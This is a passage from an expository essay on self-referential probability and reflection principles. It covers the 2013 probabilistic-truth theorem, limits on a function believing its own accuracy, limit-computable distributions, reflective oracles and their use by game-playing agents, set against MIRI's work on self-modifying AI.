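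The averaged form can still hold. Suppose the agent thinks that tomorrow's credence in G₁ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. G₁ is true only if that credence is 0.4, so today's credence is 0.5, which equals the expected value of tomorrow's credence.

An agent could technically satisfy the conditional form by giving every exact value a probability of zero. Campbell-Moore closes this loophole with a version for ranges. Conditional on the later credence being at least 0.5, the present credence should be at least 0.5, and conditional on the later credence being below 0.5, it should be below 0.5. For G₁, the present credence is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. At least one of these cases has a positive probability, so the agent can't avoid violating the requirement.

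Van Fraassen thought Reflection was uncontroversial for an agent's *present* credences, where it becomes P(A | P(A) = a) = a. Cieśliński and colleagues show that adding even this to RKf leads to a contradiction. The sentence L is equivalent to "P(L) is not 1", so L is false if P(L) = 1. The credence in L conditional on P(L) = 1 is therefore 0, but Reflection requires it to be 1. The only way to avoid this violation is to give "P(L) = 1" probability 0. Since "P(L) = 1" is equivalent to "not L", P(L) must then be 1. This proves "P(L) = 1", so Necessitation gives that statement probability 1, contradicting the probability of 0 it was just given.

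They also derive the odd result that, if RKf holds at both times along with Reflection, an agent whose credences will in fact stay the same can't be certain that they will. This is true even if the agent expects no new evidence and has no other reason to change its mind.

Schechter derives a paradox from a much weaker principle, that an ideally rational agent would give credence 0 to any statement of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Elga's replacement for the simple rule about ideal credences implies this principle, at least if the possible ideal credence functions can be listed. Let S be a sentence that is true exactly if the rational credence in S is 0. Then "S, and the rational credence in S is 0" is equivalent to "S and S", and so to S. By the principle, the rational credence in S is 0, which makes S true. But we have just proved S, so the rational credence in it should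 be above 0.

This argument doesn't use proof by contradiction or the law that every sentence is either true or false, which are often blamed for the liar paradox. Schechter lists five responses: reject the principle, accept a contradiction, deny that S has a rational credence, divide the language into levels, or deny that "S and S" is equivalent to S. All of them have drawbacks. The last step of the argument, from a proof of S to a positive credence in S, looks most questionable to me. Schechter defends it by arguing that people who accept reflection principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, which anyone may use in a proof. Without that step there is no contradiction. An agent with credence 0 in S satisfies the weak principle for S, and a problem arises only if the agent must also believe what follows from the principle.

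## A probability function that is accurate about itself to any precision

No coherent probability function can be exactly right about all its own values, but one can be accurate about each of them to within any margin we choose. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved this in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a MIRI workshop, where the group spent a week proving that successive versions failed. They found one that seemed to work a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

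MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* quotes the 2013 paper's argument against leaving some sentences undetermined, as Kripke did for truth and Campbell-Moore later did for probability. Such a language cannot express that a sentence is undetermined, and many harmless self-referential sentences become undetermined along with the liar sentence. The 2013 function gives every sentence a single number and obeys all the probability axioms.

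### Outer reflection

The function assigns probabilities to the sentences of a language that has a symbol for the function itself. Below, P outside quotation marks is the function, and P inside them is the symbol. The probability axioms don't connect the two. As *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out, a coherent function could give A probability 1 and give "P(A) = 1" probability 0. Making the symbol describe the function requires a further condition.

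The condition is outer reflection. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* calls this condition "outer" because it describes the function from outside the function's own language. The function need not assign high probability to the general claim.

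If P gives rain a probability of 0.3, then it gives probability 1 to the statement that its probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31. The same is true for the range between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and for every narrower range around 0.3. But P need not give probability 1 to the statement that its probability for rain is exactly 0.3.

In its contrapositive form, the condition is

if P("a ≤ P(A) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

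To derive this, suppose first that P(A) is below a. Then P(A) lies strictly between −1 and a, so by outer reflection the function assigns probability 1 to "−1 < P(A) < a". By coherence, it assigns probability 0 to "a ≤ P(A) ≤ b". The same reasoning works if P(A) is above b. So if the function assigns any positive probability to "a ≤ P(A) ≤ b", then P(A) does lie in that range.

The first formula uses open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. If P(A) is in an open interval, there is room on either side of it. An interval that includes its endpoints could start exactly at P(A), or even consist of that one number, so a condition for such intervals would require the exact self-knowledge that leads to contradictions.

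### What the function does with G

The sentence G is true exactly if P(G) is below 0.5. Outer reflection forces P(G) to be exactly 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, the function would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the function would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Exact self-knowledge would rule out 0.5 too, but outer reflection makes the function certain only that P(G) lies within any given margin of 0.5, such as between 0.499 and 0.501. Because G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", the function assigns probability 0.5 to P(G) being just below 0.5 and probability 0.5 to it being 0.5 or just above.

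Yudkowsky's example is a sentence that is true exactly when the function assigns it a probability below 30%. The function assigns the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%. It also assigns about a 30% probability to that value being slightly below 30%, a 70% probability to it being slightly above, and probability 1 to it being above 29.99%.

Caie wanted a rational agent to assign a probability above 0.5 to the truth about which side of 0.5 its credence in G is on. The 2013 function gives that truth exactly 0.5, which is the most a coherent function can give it.

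### Why such a function exists

The theorem applies to a consistent theory T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory, in a language without the symbol P. When P is added to the language, some coherent function on the extended language gives every axiom of T probability 1 and satisfies outer reflection for every sentence, including those that contain P.

It is hard to build such a function out of simpler ones, because a mixture of self-accurate functions need not be self-accurate. Suppose one self-accurate function gives A probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. An equal mixture of the two is coherent and gives A probability 0.5, but it also gives probability 0.5 to "P(A) < 0.3" and 0.5 to "P(A) > 0.7". It therefore assigns probability 1 to P(A) being either below 0.3 or above 0.7, although P(A) is 0.5.

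The proof gets around this by letting one function describe another, and then showing that some function describes itself.

1. **The space.** A probability function is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each sentence, so we can treat it as a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let the space consist of all coherent functions that give T's axioms probability 1, whether or not they are accurate about themselves. It isn't empty. Since T is consistent, it has a model, which is an interpretation of the language that makes T true. The function that gives 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to the rest is coherent. The space is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in it is in it too. Finally, it is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. This is because coherence consists of equations such as P(A) = P(A and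 B) + P(A and not B), which still hold in the limit. A closed part of this cube is compact, so every infinite sequence in the space has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space.

2. **The map.** For each function P in the space, list all the statements of the form "a < P(A) < b" that are true of it. Map P to the set of functions Q that give every statement on the list probability 1. Each such Q describes P correctly, though it may disagree with P about everything else. If P gives rain 0.3, Q might give rain 0.9, provided it is certain that P's value is within any margin of 0.3.

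3. **Every function has a correct description.** Take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as the function P. Every statement on the list is then true. T is still true as well, because its axioms don't mention the symbol. The function that gives 1 to whatever is true under this interpretation and 0 to everything else describes P correctly.

4. **Correct descriptions mix.** If two functions both give probability 1 to every statement on P's list, so does any mixture of them. The set of functions that describe P is therefore convex.

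5. **The map has a closed graph.** Suppose that the functions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ describes the matching Pₙ. Then Q has to describe P. To check this, suppose a < P(A) < b. From some point in the sequence onward, Pₙ(A) is also strictly between a and b, so Qₙ gives "a < P(A) < b" probability 1. The limit Q must therefore do the same.

6. **The fixed point.** Kakutani's fixed-point theorem concerns maps that send each point of a non-empty, compact, convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of it. If such a map has a closed graph, at least one point belongs to the set it is sent to. Here, that point is a function that describes itself correctly, so it satisfies outer reflection.

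Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions. Readers of the announcement pointed out that the proof needs an existing extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

Step 5 depends on the intervals being open. Suppose Pₙ(A) = 0.5 − 1/n, so P(A) = 0.5 in the limit. The closed interval [0.5, 1] contains this limit but none of the earlier values. Every Qₙ could assign probability 1 to the value being below 0.5, and Q would then do the same.

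We can see how the fixed point arises by looking at G alone.

| Probability that P gives to G | Probability that a function describing P can give to G |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 |

When a function describes itself, both columns must contain the same number, which is possible only at 0.5. The middle row allows any number because a correct description must place P's value within every positive margin of 0.5 but can leave open whether it is slightly below 0.5. If descriptions had to be exact, the middle row would allow only 0, and the columns would never match.

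Self-accurate functions can differ in the probabilities they give to other sentences. Let H be a sentence that is true if and only if P(H) is above 0.5. Some self-accurate functions give H probability 1, and others give it 0. The theorem therefore doesn't identify one correct set of probabilities, and it gives an agent no reason to choose one of these functions over another.

### Early objections

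A slip in the first draft made the theorem trivial by requiring outer reflection only for sentences of the original language, which doesn't contain the symbol P. A reader noticed that a function whose only values are 0 and 1 would meet this requirement. We could take any model of T, assign 1 to the original sentences that are true in it and 0 to the others, and interpret P as giving these values. The requirement doesn't cover the function's value for G, because G contains P. One author replied that the theorem's statement was missing a prime mark, which distinguished the extended language from the original one. The proof already established the stronger result, which rules out the trivial function because it requires P(G) to be 0.5.

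The proof's convexity claim is correct because the space contains all the coherent functions that give T probability 1. Another reader worried about the claim because they took the space to contain only self-accurate functions, and the mixture example shows that set isn't convex.

Another objection was that the theorem assumes T doesn't mention P, which seems to limit what the function can reason about. Set theory, for example, has an axiom for each property, which lets us collect the members of a given set that have the property. As first stated, the theorem covered only properties that don't involve probabilities. The reader who raised this suggested allowing such properties too, since step 3 needs only a model in which T holds however we interpret the symbol P, and the standard models of set theory still satisfy these axioms when the properties involve P. The author who replied agreed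 that this should work.

The most persistent complaint was that outer reflection goes in only one direction. A full theory of truth would contain both "if A, then A is true" and "if A is true, then A". Many existing theories keep only one of these, so a probabilistic version of such a theory would not be much of an advance. A reader asked what stops the function from trivially satisfying the condition by giving probability 1 to *every* statement of the form "a < P(A) < b".

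Because the function is coherent, it can't be certain both that its value for A is below 0.4 and that it is above 0.6. This gives outer reflection its contrapositive form, which supplies the other direction except at the endpoints. If the function is certain that "a < P(A) < b", then P(A) lies between a and b or equals one of them. The author who replied would have preferred exact statements but considered the limitation modest, adding that when writing code, "I never count on exact comparisons of floats anyway". (Floats are the rounded decimals that computers use.) The reader accepted this.

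Someone else still thought a better result might be possible, and would have been satisfied only by a proof that it wasn't. That reader had suggested closed intervals, which include their endpoints, but the authors had tried them without success. G shows that the first formula can't include the endpoints, because every value of P(G) would then lead to a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.5 or more, the function would have to be certain that "0.5 ≤ P(G) ≤ 1", and therefore that G is false. If P(G) were less than 0.5, it would have to be certain that its value is at most some number below 0.5, and therefore that G is true.

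The reverse direction can't exclude the endpoints either, as the sentence L shows, which is true exactly if P(L) is below 1. If P(L) were below 1, outer reflection would make the function certain of "P(L) < 1", and therefore of L, which is a contradiction, so P(L) must be 1. Since L is equivalent to "P(L) < 1", the function is certain that its value for L is below 1, although the value is exactly 1. Neither formula can therefore be made stronger at the endpoints.

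A reader also suspected that L leads to an outright inconsistency. We have just proved that P(L) = 1, so if the function's own theory could carry out the same proof, it could refute L, to which the function gives probability 1. But our proof uses outer reflection as a general principle. The function is certain of each true statement of the form "a < P(A) < b", but these statements don't together imply the general principle. Similarly, Cieśliński and colleagues found that their system becomes inconsistent if it includes a principle of this kind as an axiom.

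### The function's errors about itself

The function assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(L) is below 1. The error is smaller than any positive rational number, but it affects which sets of models the function can give positive probability.

A model of arithmetic is standard if its whole numbers are just 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axioms also have non-standard models, which contain extra whole numbers larger than all of these. If N is one of the extra numbers, 1/N is an infinitesimal, meaning it is positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

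The function must give the standard models a total probability of zero:

1. Since P(L) = 1, the function is certain of L, and therefore of "P(L) < 1".
2. For every ordinary whole number n from 2 upward, P(L) is above 1 − 1/n. By outer reflection, the function is certain of "P(L) > 1 − 1/n".
3. Because the function is coherent, its values are a weighted average over models. When it is certain of a statement, the models in which the statement is false have a total weight of zero.
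4. Steps 1 and 2 give an infinite list of statements, one for each whole number and one more. The models that violate at least one of them still have a total weight of zero, because a list of zeros adds up to zero.
5. In every other model, P(L) falls short of 1 by a positive amount that is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. Standard models don't contain such an amount, so they all belong to the group with zero weight.

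This is less serious than it sounds, because non-standard models can agree with the standard one about every sentence of ordinary arithmetic. If the theory T were the set of all true arithmetical sentences, the function would give each of them probability 1 and still give the standard models probability zero. Its mistakes would be confined to sentences about its own probabilities.

Step 4 also assumes that infinitely many weights of zero add up to zero. If we require this only for finite lists of weights, we can represent the same function with weights on standard models alone.

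The peculiarity in the function's beliefs remains however we represent them. The function assigns probability 1 to P(L) being below 1, so if T includes basic facts about numbers, it also assigns probability 1 to P(L) being at most 1 − 1/n for *some* whole number n. Yet for each particular n, it assigns probability 1 to P(L) being greater than 1 − 1/n. This is a probabilistic version of ω-inconsistency, the defect that led Cieśliński and colleagues to reject one of their own systems. It seems more tolerable here because the differences are too small to affect any ordinary decision.

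A probability function tied to the standard numbers has a different problem, which is that no formula of arithmetic can define it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers a framework, due to Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, that fixes the meaning of arithmetic by the standard model. In it, a probability function gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define the function, "P(A) = 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. We can still define the function's values for simple empirical sentences, but the paper calls this unsatisfying because the richer language was meant to assign probabilities to more complex sentences.

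The 2013 function also never gives positive probability to a complete description of the world. Suppose it gives some sentence A probability 0.6. The diagonal lemma lets us construct a sentence B that is true exactly when A is true and B's probability is below 0.3. By the reasoning we used for G, B must have probability 0.3, so it divides A's probability in half. We can divide each half in the same way, without end. A complete description determines whether each of these sentences is true, so its probability must be 0.

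*Infinitesimally False*, a later post by Abram Demski and others, uses infinitesimals for truth instead of probability. It starts with a logic whose truth values range continuously from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the liar gets the value 0.5. Greg Restall showed in 1994 that a paradox involving infinitely many sentences causes a problem when this logic is combined with arithmetic. The post proposes a truth value infinitesimally below 1 for Restall's sentence. Demski and his coauthors aren't sure that the resulting theory can express its own truth, because it may express only the truth of smaller theories. The theory also can't contain an exact test for the value 0, much as the 2013 function can't determine exactly whether a probability is 1.

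### What the theorem offered self-modifying AI

The group wanted the theorem because of the Löbian obstacle. A program that relies on formal proof can fully trust only successors whose proof systems are weaker than its own. An AI limited to such successors would have less mathematics to reason with after each rewrite, and so would lose ability. Yudkowsky presented Christiano's approach as a new way to attack this problem. A system that can't prove its own reasoning is sound might still be able to assign a high probability to that reasoning being right.

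MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, and as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The paper concludes that Tarski's result arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. This seems fair for sentences like G, where the function is as accurate as a coherent function can be. But a symbol for probability does not do everything a symbol for truth would do, since the function gives L probability 1 even though L is false of the function.

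Yudkowsky also mentioned a possible use in set theory, which was at an even earlier stage. In naive set theory, every property defines a set, which leads to Russell's paradox of the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. In a probabilistic version, Russell's set could contain itself with probability 0.5.

The announcement said explicitly that the Löbian obstacle remained. The group had not worked out whether or how an agent could use the theorem to approve a successor. They also had no way to compute the function, since Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists without giving a method for finding it. Yudkowsky asked for a version of the theory that a computer could in principle run, and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent using it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later gave a version for a machine that can consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical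 device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes logical inductors, which are computable and whose errors about their own probabilities shrink over time.

Some readers doubted that this mattered for AI. One argued that the systems most likely to reach human-level intelligence would not depend on formal proofs. The reply was that the main issue was whether an agent could have thoughts such as "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true" without running into paradoxes, rather than how strong a proof system was. The theorem doesn't yet show that an agent can do this, because an agent with these probabilities would satisfy outer reflection without believing that it does.

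Another reader found a difficulty for agents that use such a function to make decisions. Let K be a sentence that is true exactly if its probability is below 0.1. Its probability is then 0.1. An agent can choose option A, which pays $10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, or option B, which always pays $5. Option A is worth $9 on average, so the agent should choose it. But suppose the agent evaluates each option conditional on choosing that option, and is already certain that it will choose B. The probability that it chooses A is then zero or infinitesimal, and outer reflection doesn't constrain probabilities conditional on such an unlikely event. Conditional on the agent choosing A, K could have a probability above 0.5. A would then look worth less than $5, and the agent would choose B, as it expected.

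The agent in this example is coherent, satisfies outer reflection and is right about what it will do, but it gives up $4 on average. A second reader, who had run into similar problems, explained why it might not help to strengthen the condition so that outer reflection also holds on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The agent would then conclude, on that supposition, that A was the worse option, which contradicts the supposition because the agent always chooses the option it considers best.

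## What such a function can believe about its own accuracy, and how far it can be computed

We can prove that the 2013 function satisfies outer reflection, meaning that it describes its own probabilities accurately. But an agent with this function can use that fact only if the function itself gives it a high probability, a requirement called inner reflection. This matters when the agent is about to leave a decision to a copy with the same probability function. To justify doing so, the agent might reason that the copy's probabilities are accurate, so whatever the copy considers likely probably is likely.

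The function already has the beliefs it needs about particular sentences, such as the belief that its probability for rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31. Inner reflection concerns the general claim that the function is accurate about every sentence. An agent needs the general claim because it can't list in advance all the questions its copy will face.

### Why accuracy rules out belief in accuracy

Let R be the statement that P is coherent, gives probability 1 to every theorem of the base theory T, and satisfies outer reflection for every sentence and every pair of rational numbers. Any function that satisfies R must give R probability 0. The proof uses the sentence L, which is true if and only if P(L) is below 1.

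1. Suppose R is true. Then P(L) must be 1, by the earlier argument from outer reflection.
2. That argument uses only R, logic and basic arithmetic. T can therefore prove "if R, then P(L) = 1".
3. If P(L) = 1, then L is false, because L is equivalent to "P(L) < 1". T can therefore prove "if R, then not L".
4. The function gives this theorem probability 1, so P(R) is at most P(not L).
5. Step 1 showed that P(L) = 1, so P(not L) = 0. Therefore P(R) = 0.

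The result came out of an attempt to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about itself. Its designers hoped the logic would give positive probability to a principle like R, even if it wasn't certain of its own accuracy. It could then conditionalize on the principle and gain more self-trust each time it repeated the step. This can't work if the principle has probability 0, because probabilities conditional on it are then undefined.

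As we saw, the function is certain that P(L) is below 1. If it is also certain of its own coherence, it is certain that it gives the sentence "P(L) < 1" the same probability as L, which is below 1. So it gives this sentence probability 1 while being certain that it gives it a lower probability. It therefore believes that it violates outer reflection, by an amount smaller than any positive rational number.

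A coherent function can be certain of R if we give up outer reflection. To construct one, we interpret the symbol P as the 2013 function and let Q assign 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation and 0 to the rest. R is true of the 2013 function, so Q is certain of R. But Q's beliefs about P describe the 2013 function, not Q itself. Q is certain that P(L) = 1, yet its own probability for L is 0. An agent that used Q would be sure of its own accuracy and completely wrong about some of its credences.

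A looser principle would require only that, for some small margin ε, whenever P(A) lies between a and b, the function assigns a probability above 1 − ε to the statement that P(A) lies between a − ε and b + ε. For each particular A, a and b, every coherent function with outer reflection assigns probability 1 to the statement that it meets this requirement. Christiano appears to have had a proof that, when ε is small, no such function can assign probability 1 to meeting it for all sentences at once, but an online discussion gives only an outline of the proof.

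### Being right on average

A weaker condition does allow a function to believe in its own accuracy. Let E(X) be the function's expected value for an uncertain quantity X, and put E in quotation marks for the symbol that stands for the function in its own language. The condition is

E("E(X)") = E(X)

for every X that the base theory can define and place within fixed bounds. This is Goldstein's equation for later expectations, E₀(X) = E₀(E₁(X)), with the agent's present self in place of its later one. The function may overestimate or underestimate its own expected values, as long as the possible errors cancel out.

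For example, a function could have these beliefs about its probability for L:

| Possible value of P(L) | Probability that the function gives to this value | L would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | true |
| 1 | 1/3 | false |

L is true only in the first row, so the function's probability for L is 2/3. The average of the possible values is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1, which is also 2/3. The function is right on average, although it gives no probability to the correct value, 2/3.

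The impossibility proof then fails at its first step. A function that is only right on average need not give L probability 1, so it can believe that it is right on average without refuting L. Such a function can have either value in the table. The 2013 function gives L probability 1, and a function that believed its probability for L was equally likely to be 0 or 1 would give L probability 0.5.

A proof from December 2015 extends this from L to all bounded quantities. Call a function balanced if it is right on average about all its own expected values. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem again, but with a different map. It sends each function F to all the functions G that satisfy two conditions:

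- G expects the symbol E to have F's values, so G("E(X)") = F(X) for every X.
- G gives a probability of at least 1 − d to the statement that E is balanced, where d is the distance from F to the nearest balanced function.

If a function belongs to the set it is sent to, the first condition makes it balanced. Its distance d is then 0, so by the second condition it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is balanced.

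For Kakutani's theorem to apply, every F must have at least one such G. This is easy if F is balanced, because we can interpret the symbol E as F. If F is not balanced, an exact description of F would give probability 0 to its being balanced. The proof therefore describes F only on average. Let H be the nearest balanced function, and define a third function J by

J(X) = H(X) + (F(X) − H(X)) / d.

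J differs from H in the same direction as F does, but by more. Let G be a mixture that gives weight 1 − d to the possibility that E behaves like H and weight d to E behaving like J. Under G, the expected value of E(X) is (1 − d) × H(X) + d × J(X), which equals F(X). G also assigns a probability of at least 1 − d to E being balanced, because H is balanced.

Suppose F(X) = 0.6, H(X) = 0.5 and d = 0.05. Then J(X) is 0.5 + 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.5, and the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.6. G assigns a probability of at least 0.95 to E being balanced. A value of 2.5 is impossible if X is always between 0 and 1, so the base theory must be too weak to exclude it, and the proof builds one that puts only very loose limits on the values of E. Outer reflection rules out such a mixture, because a correct description would have to assign probability 1 to each value lying very close to F's.

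The author credited a colleague, Sam Eisenstat, with finding a significant gap in an earlier version, and warned that nobody had yet checked the new one. The mixing step is simple arithmetic, so any remaining mistake is more likely to be in how the base theory is constructed. That theory has to treat statements about E as quantities with expected values of their own while leaving those values almost unrestricted.

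Even if the proof is correct, being right on average is a weak basis for trust. The party planner whose credence would be overwritten with a random number was also right on average about its evening credence in rain, yet it had good reason not to leave the decision until then. Similarly, in the example with L, L is true on the supposition that P(L) is 0.5, so the function's conditional probability for L is 1, not 0.5. An agent with such a function expects its copy's estimates to be neither too high nor too low overall, but could still have good reasons to overrule particular ones.

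### Computing a self-accurate function in the limit

An agent that could believe in its own accuracy would still need a way to calculate its probabilities. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) distinguish several senses in which a program can compute a number. In the strongest sense relevant here, the program returns an answer to any precision we choose. A program computes a number in the limit if its endless series of guesses converges on the number, with no indication of how close the current guess is.

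For example, no program can decide in general whether other programs ever stop, but a program can do it in the limit. It runs the other program and outputs "no" until that program stops, then switches to "yes". The output is always right eventually, but while it is still "no" we can't tell whether it will change. Computing in the limit is equivalent to computing with a halting oracle, which would answer such questions directly.

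If a theory includes arithmetic, no program can compute a coherent probability function over its sentences to arbitrary precision, even if the function doesn't have to be accurate about itself. A coherent function gives provable sentences probability 1 and refutable ones probability 0. If a program could compute its values to any precision, we could refine the estimate for any sentence until it excluded either 0 or 1. Excluding 0 would show that the sentence is not refutable, and excluding 1 would show that it is not provable. This procedure would always finish and would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

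*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* comes close to this limit with a function that satisfies outer reflection and is computable in the limit. In the 2013 theorem, P was a new symbol that the base theory did not constrain. Here, an ordinary formula of arithmetic defines the function, and the function has to be accurate about what that formula describes. This makes the fixed-point argument harder, because the base theory may prove facts about the formula. If the theory proved that the formula gives some sentence a probability above 0.4, no coherent description could fit a candidate function that gives that sentence a probability of 0.3, and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

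The solution is to define the function so that the theory can't prove anything informative about it. The calculation has two steps:

1. Search for a proof in the base theory that the function does *not* behave in some particular way, where each way is a finite list of ranges for its values. If there is such a proof, behave in exactly that way.
2. If there is no such proof, produce a coherent function that satisfies outer reflection.

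Suppose the theory could prove that the function's value for some sentence isn't between 0.2 and 0.4. By step 1, the function would give that sentence a value between 0.2 and 0.4. The theory could prove this too, from the steps of the calculation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore has no such proofs, and the calculation always reaches step 2. Every candidate function then has a consistent description, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists. To find its values, the calculation lists a complete set of statements about a coherent function that satisfies outer reflection. It uses the halting oracle to check that each new statement is consistent with the earlier ones, then reads off the values with increasing precision.

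A strong enough theory, such as standard set theory, can prove that if the theory is consistent, the function is coherent and satisfies outer reflection. The function gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves, including this implication. But by the impossibility proof, it gives probability 0 to having both properties, so even though it is accurate about its own probabilities, it must wrongly give probability 0 to the theory being consistent.

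A commenter on the post was not very worried that the theory can prove so little about the function, because an agent could instead condition on observations of its own behavior. The commenter thought the important next step was to find a function that assigns positive probability to its own reflection principle, which would require a weaker principle. The post includes a conjecture that the condition of being right on average can be made definable in a similar way.

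### Reflective oracles

An agent in a world with other agents needs to predict what programs, including its own, will do. It can't always do this by running them. If two agents try to choose their actions by simulating each other, neither simulation ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the same oracle.

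In *Topological truth predicates*, Benya_Fallenstein (2014) borrowed a solution from game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be stable, because the loser would always want to switch. But if both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Benya_Fallenstein proposed a device that answers questions about a world containing the device itself and can answer some of them at random. Christiano suggested in a comment that computer scientists would find the idea easier to follow in terms of programs and oracles, a version he and Jessica Taylor had worked out in 2013.

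Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, developed that version. The oracle takes a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a rational number p. It answers the question "Does M return 1 with a probability above p?" The program may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
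- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, the program would return 1 with a probability above 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time and q would be 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time and q would be 0. So q must be 0.5. The program then returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, so the oracle can answer at random.

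The program corresponds to the sentence G, which the 2013 function must assign probability 0.5. No single query to the oracle can establish that the program's probability is exactly 0.5. But as Wyeth and colleagues point out, a program can find any probability as precisely as needed by repeatedly querying the oracle about the midpoint of the remaining range. If a midpoint is exactly the probability, the oracle may return either answer, but the search converges on the right number either way.

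Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by using an extension of Kakutani's theorem. They also give a more elementary proof for a finite list of questions by turning the oracle into a game. If there are n questions, and each program calls the oracle at most B times and asks only questions on the list, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. It also has B players that copy the main player, to provide independent answers for repeated calls, and B more whose payoffs force the copies to match. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives a set of answers that follows the oracle's rules.

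### How agents with a reflective oracle reach equilibrium

An agent can use a single question to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a helper program that simulates the world under each action and returns 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2.

The helper returns 1 with a probability above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 0.5, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It never has to run the helper, so it can't get stuck in a loop. The oracle may answer at random only when the actions are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent then takes.

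Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The helper returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let q be the probability that the other player chooses heads. The player who wants a match wins with probability q by choosing heads and 1 − q by choosing tails. Its helper therefore returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q. This player chooses heads if q is above 0.5 and tails if q is below 0.5. The other player does the reverse. Both rules hold only if each player chooses heads with probability 0.5. Neither agent was programmed to toss a coin, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

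Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for every game with finitely many players and actions. If the oracle is reflective, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. The agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Benya_Fallenstein confirmed this in reply to a reader and added that it was not meant as a recommendation.

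### The grain of truth problem

The agents in these games know each other's programs. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who instead have to learn each other's strategies during a game that repeats forever. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player chooses a best response to its beliefs and its initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the simplest version, this means that each player initially gives a positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

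This condition is hard to meet because the others' strategies are also best responses to beliefs. We need a class of strategies that includes the best response to uncertainty about which member the opponent is using. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every strategy in it cooperates until some fixed round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But a player who considers only this class can't learn to predict anyone who behaves differently.

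The class of all computable strategies is large enough, but the best response to uncertainty over that class generally isn't computable, so it falls outside the class. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, has the same problem. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI.

Reflective oracles make it possible to close the circle. Let the class contain every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out. It has the required property for three reasons:

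- **Every program counts.** Some programs may run forever without choosing an action. The oracle's answers assign the missing probability to the available actions, so every program defines a complete strategy. A player can therefore consider all programs without having to find out which ones stop.
- **Uncertainty over the class stays in the class.** A program with the oracle can calculate a strategy that gives at least some fixed share of its probability to whatever any given member of the class would do.
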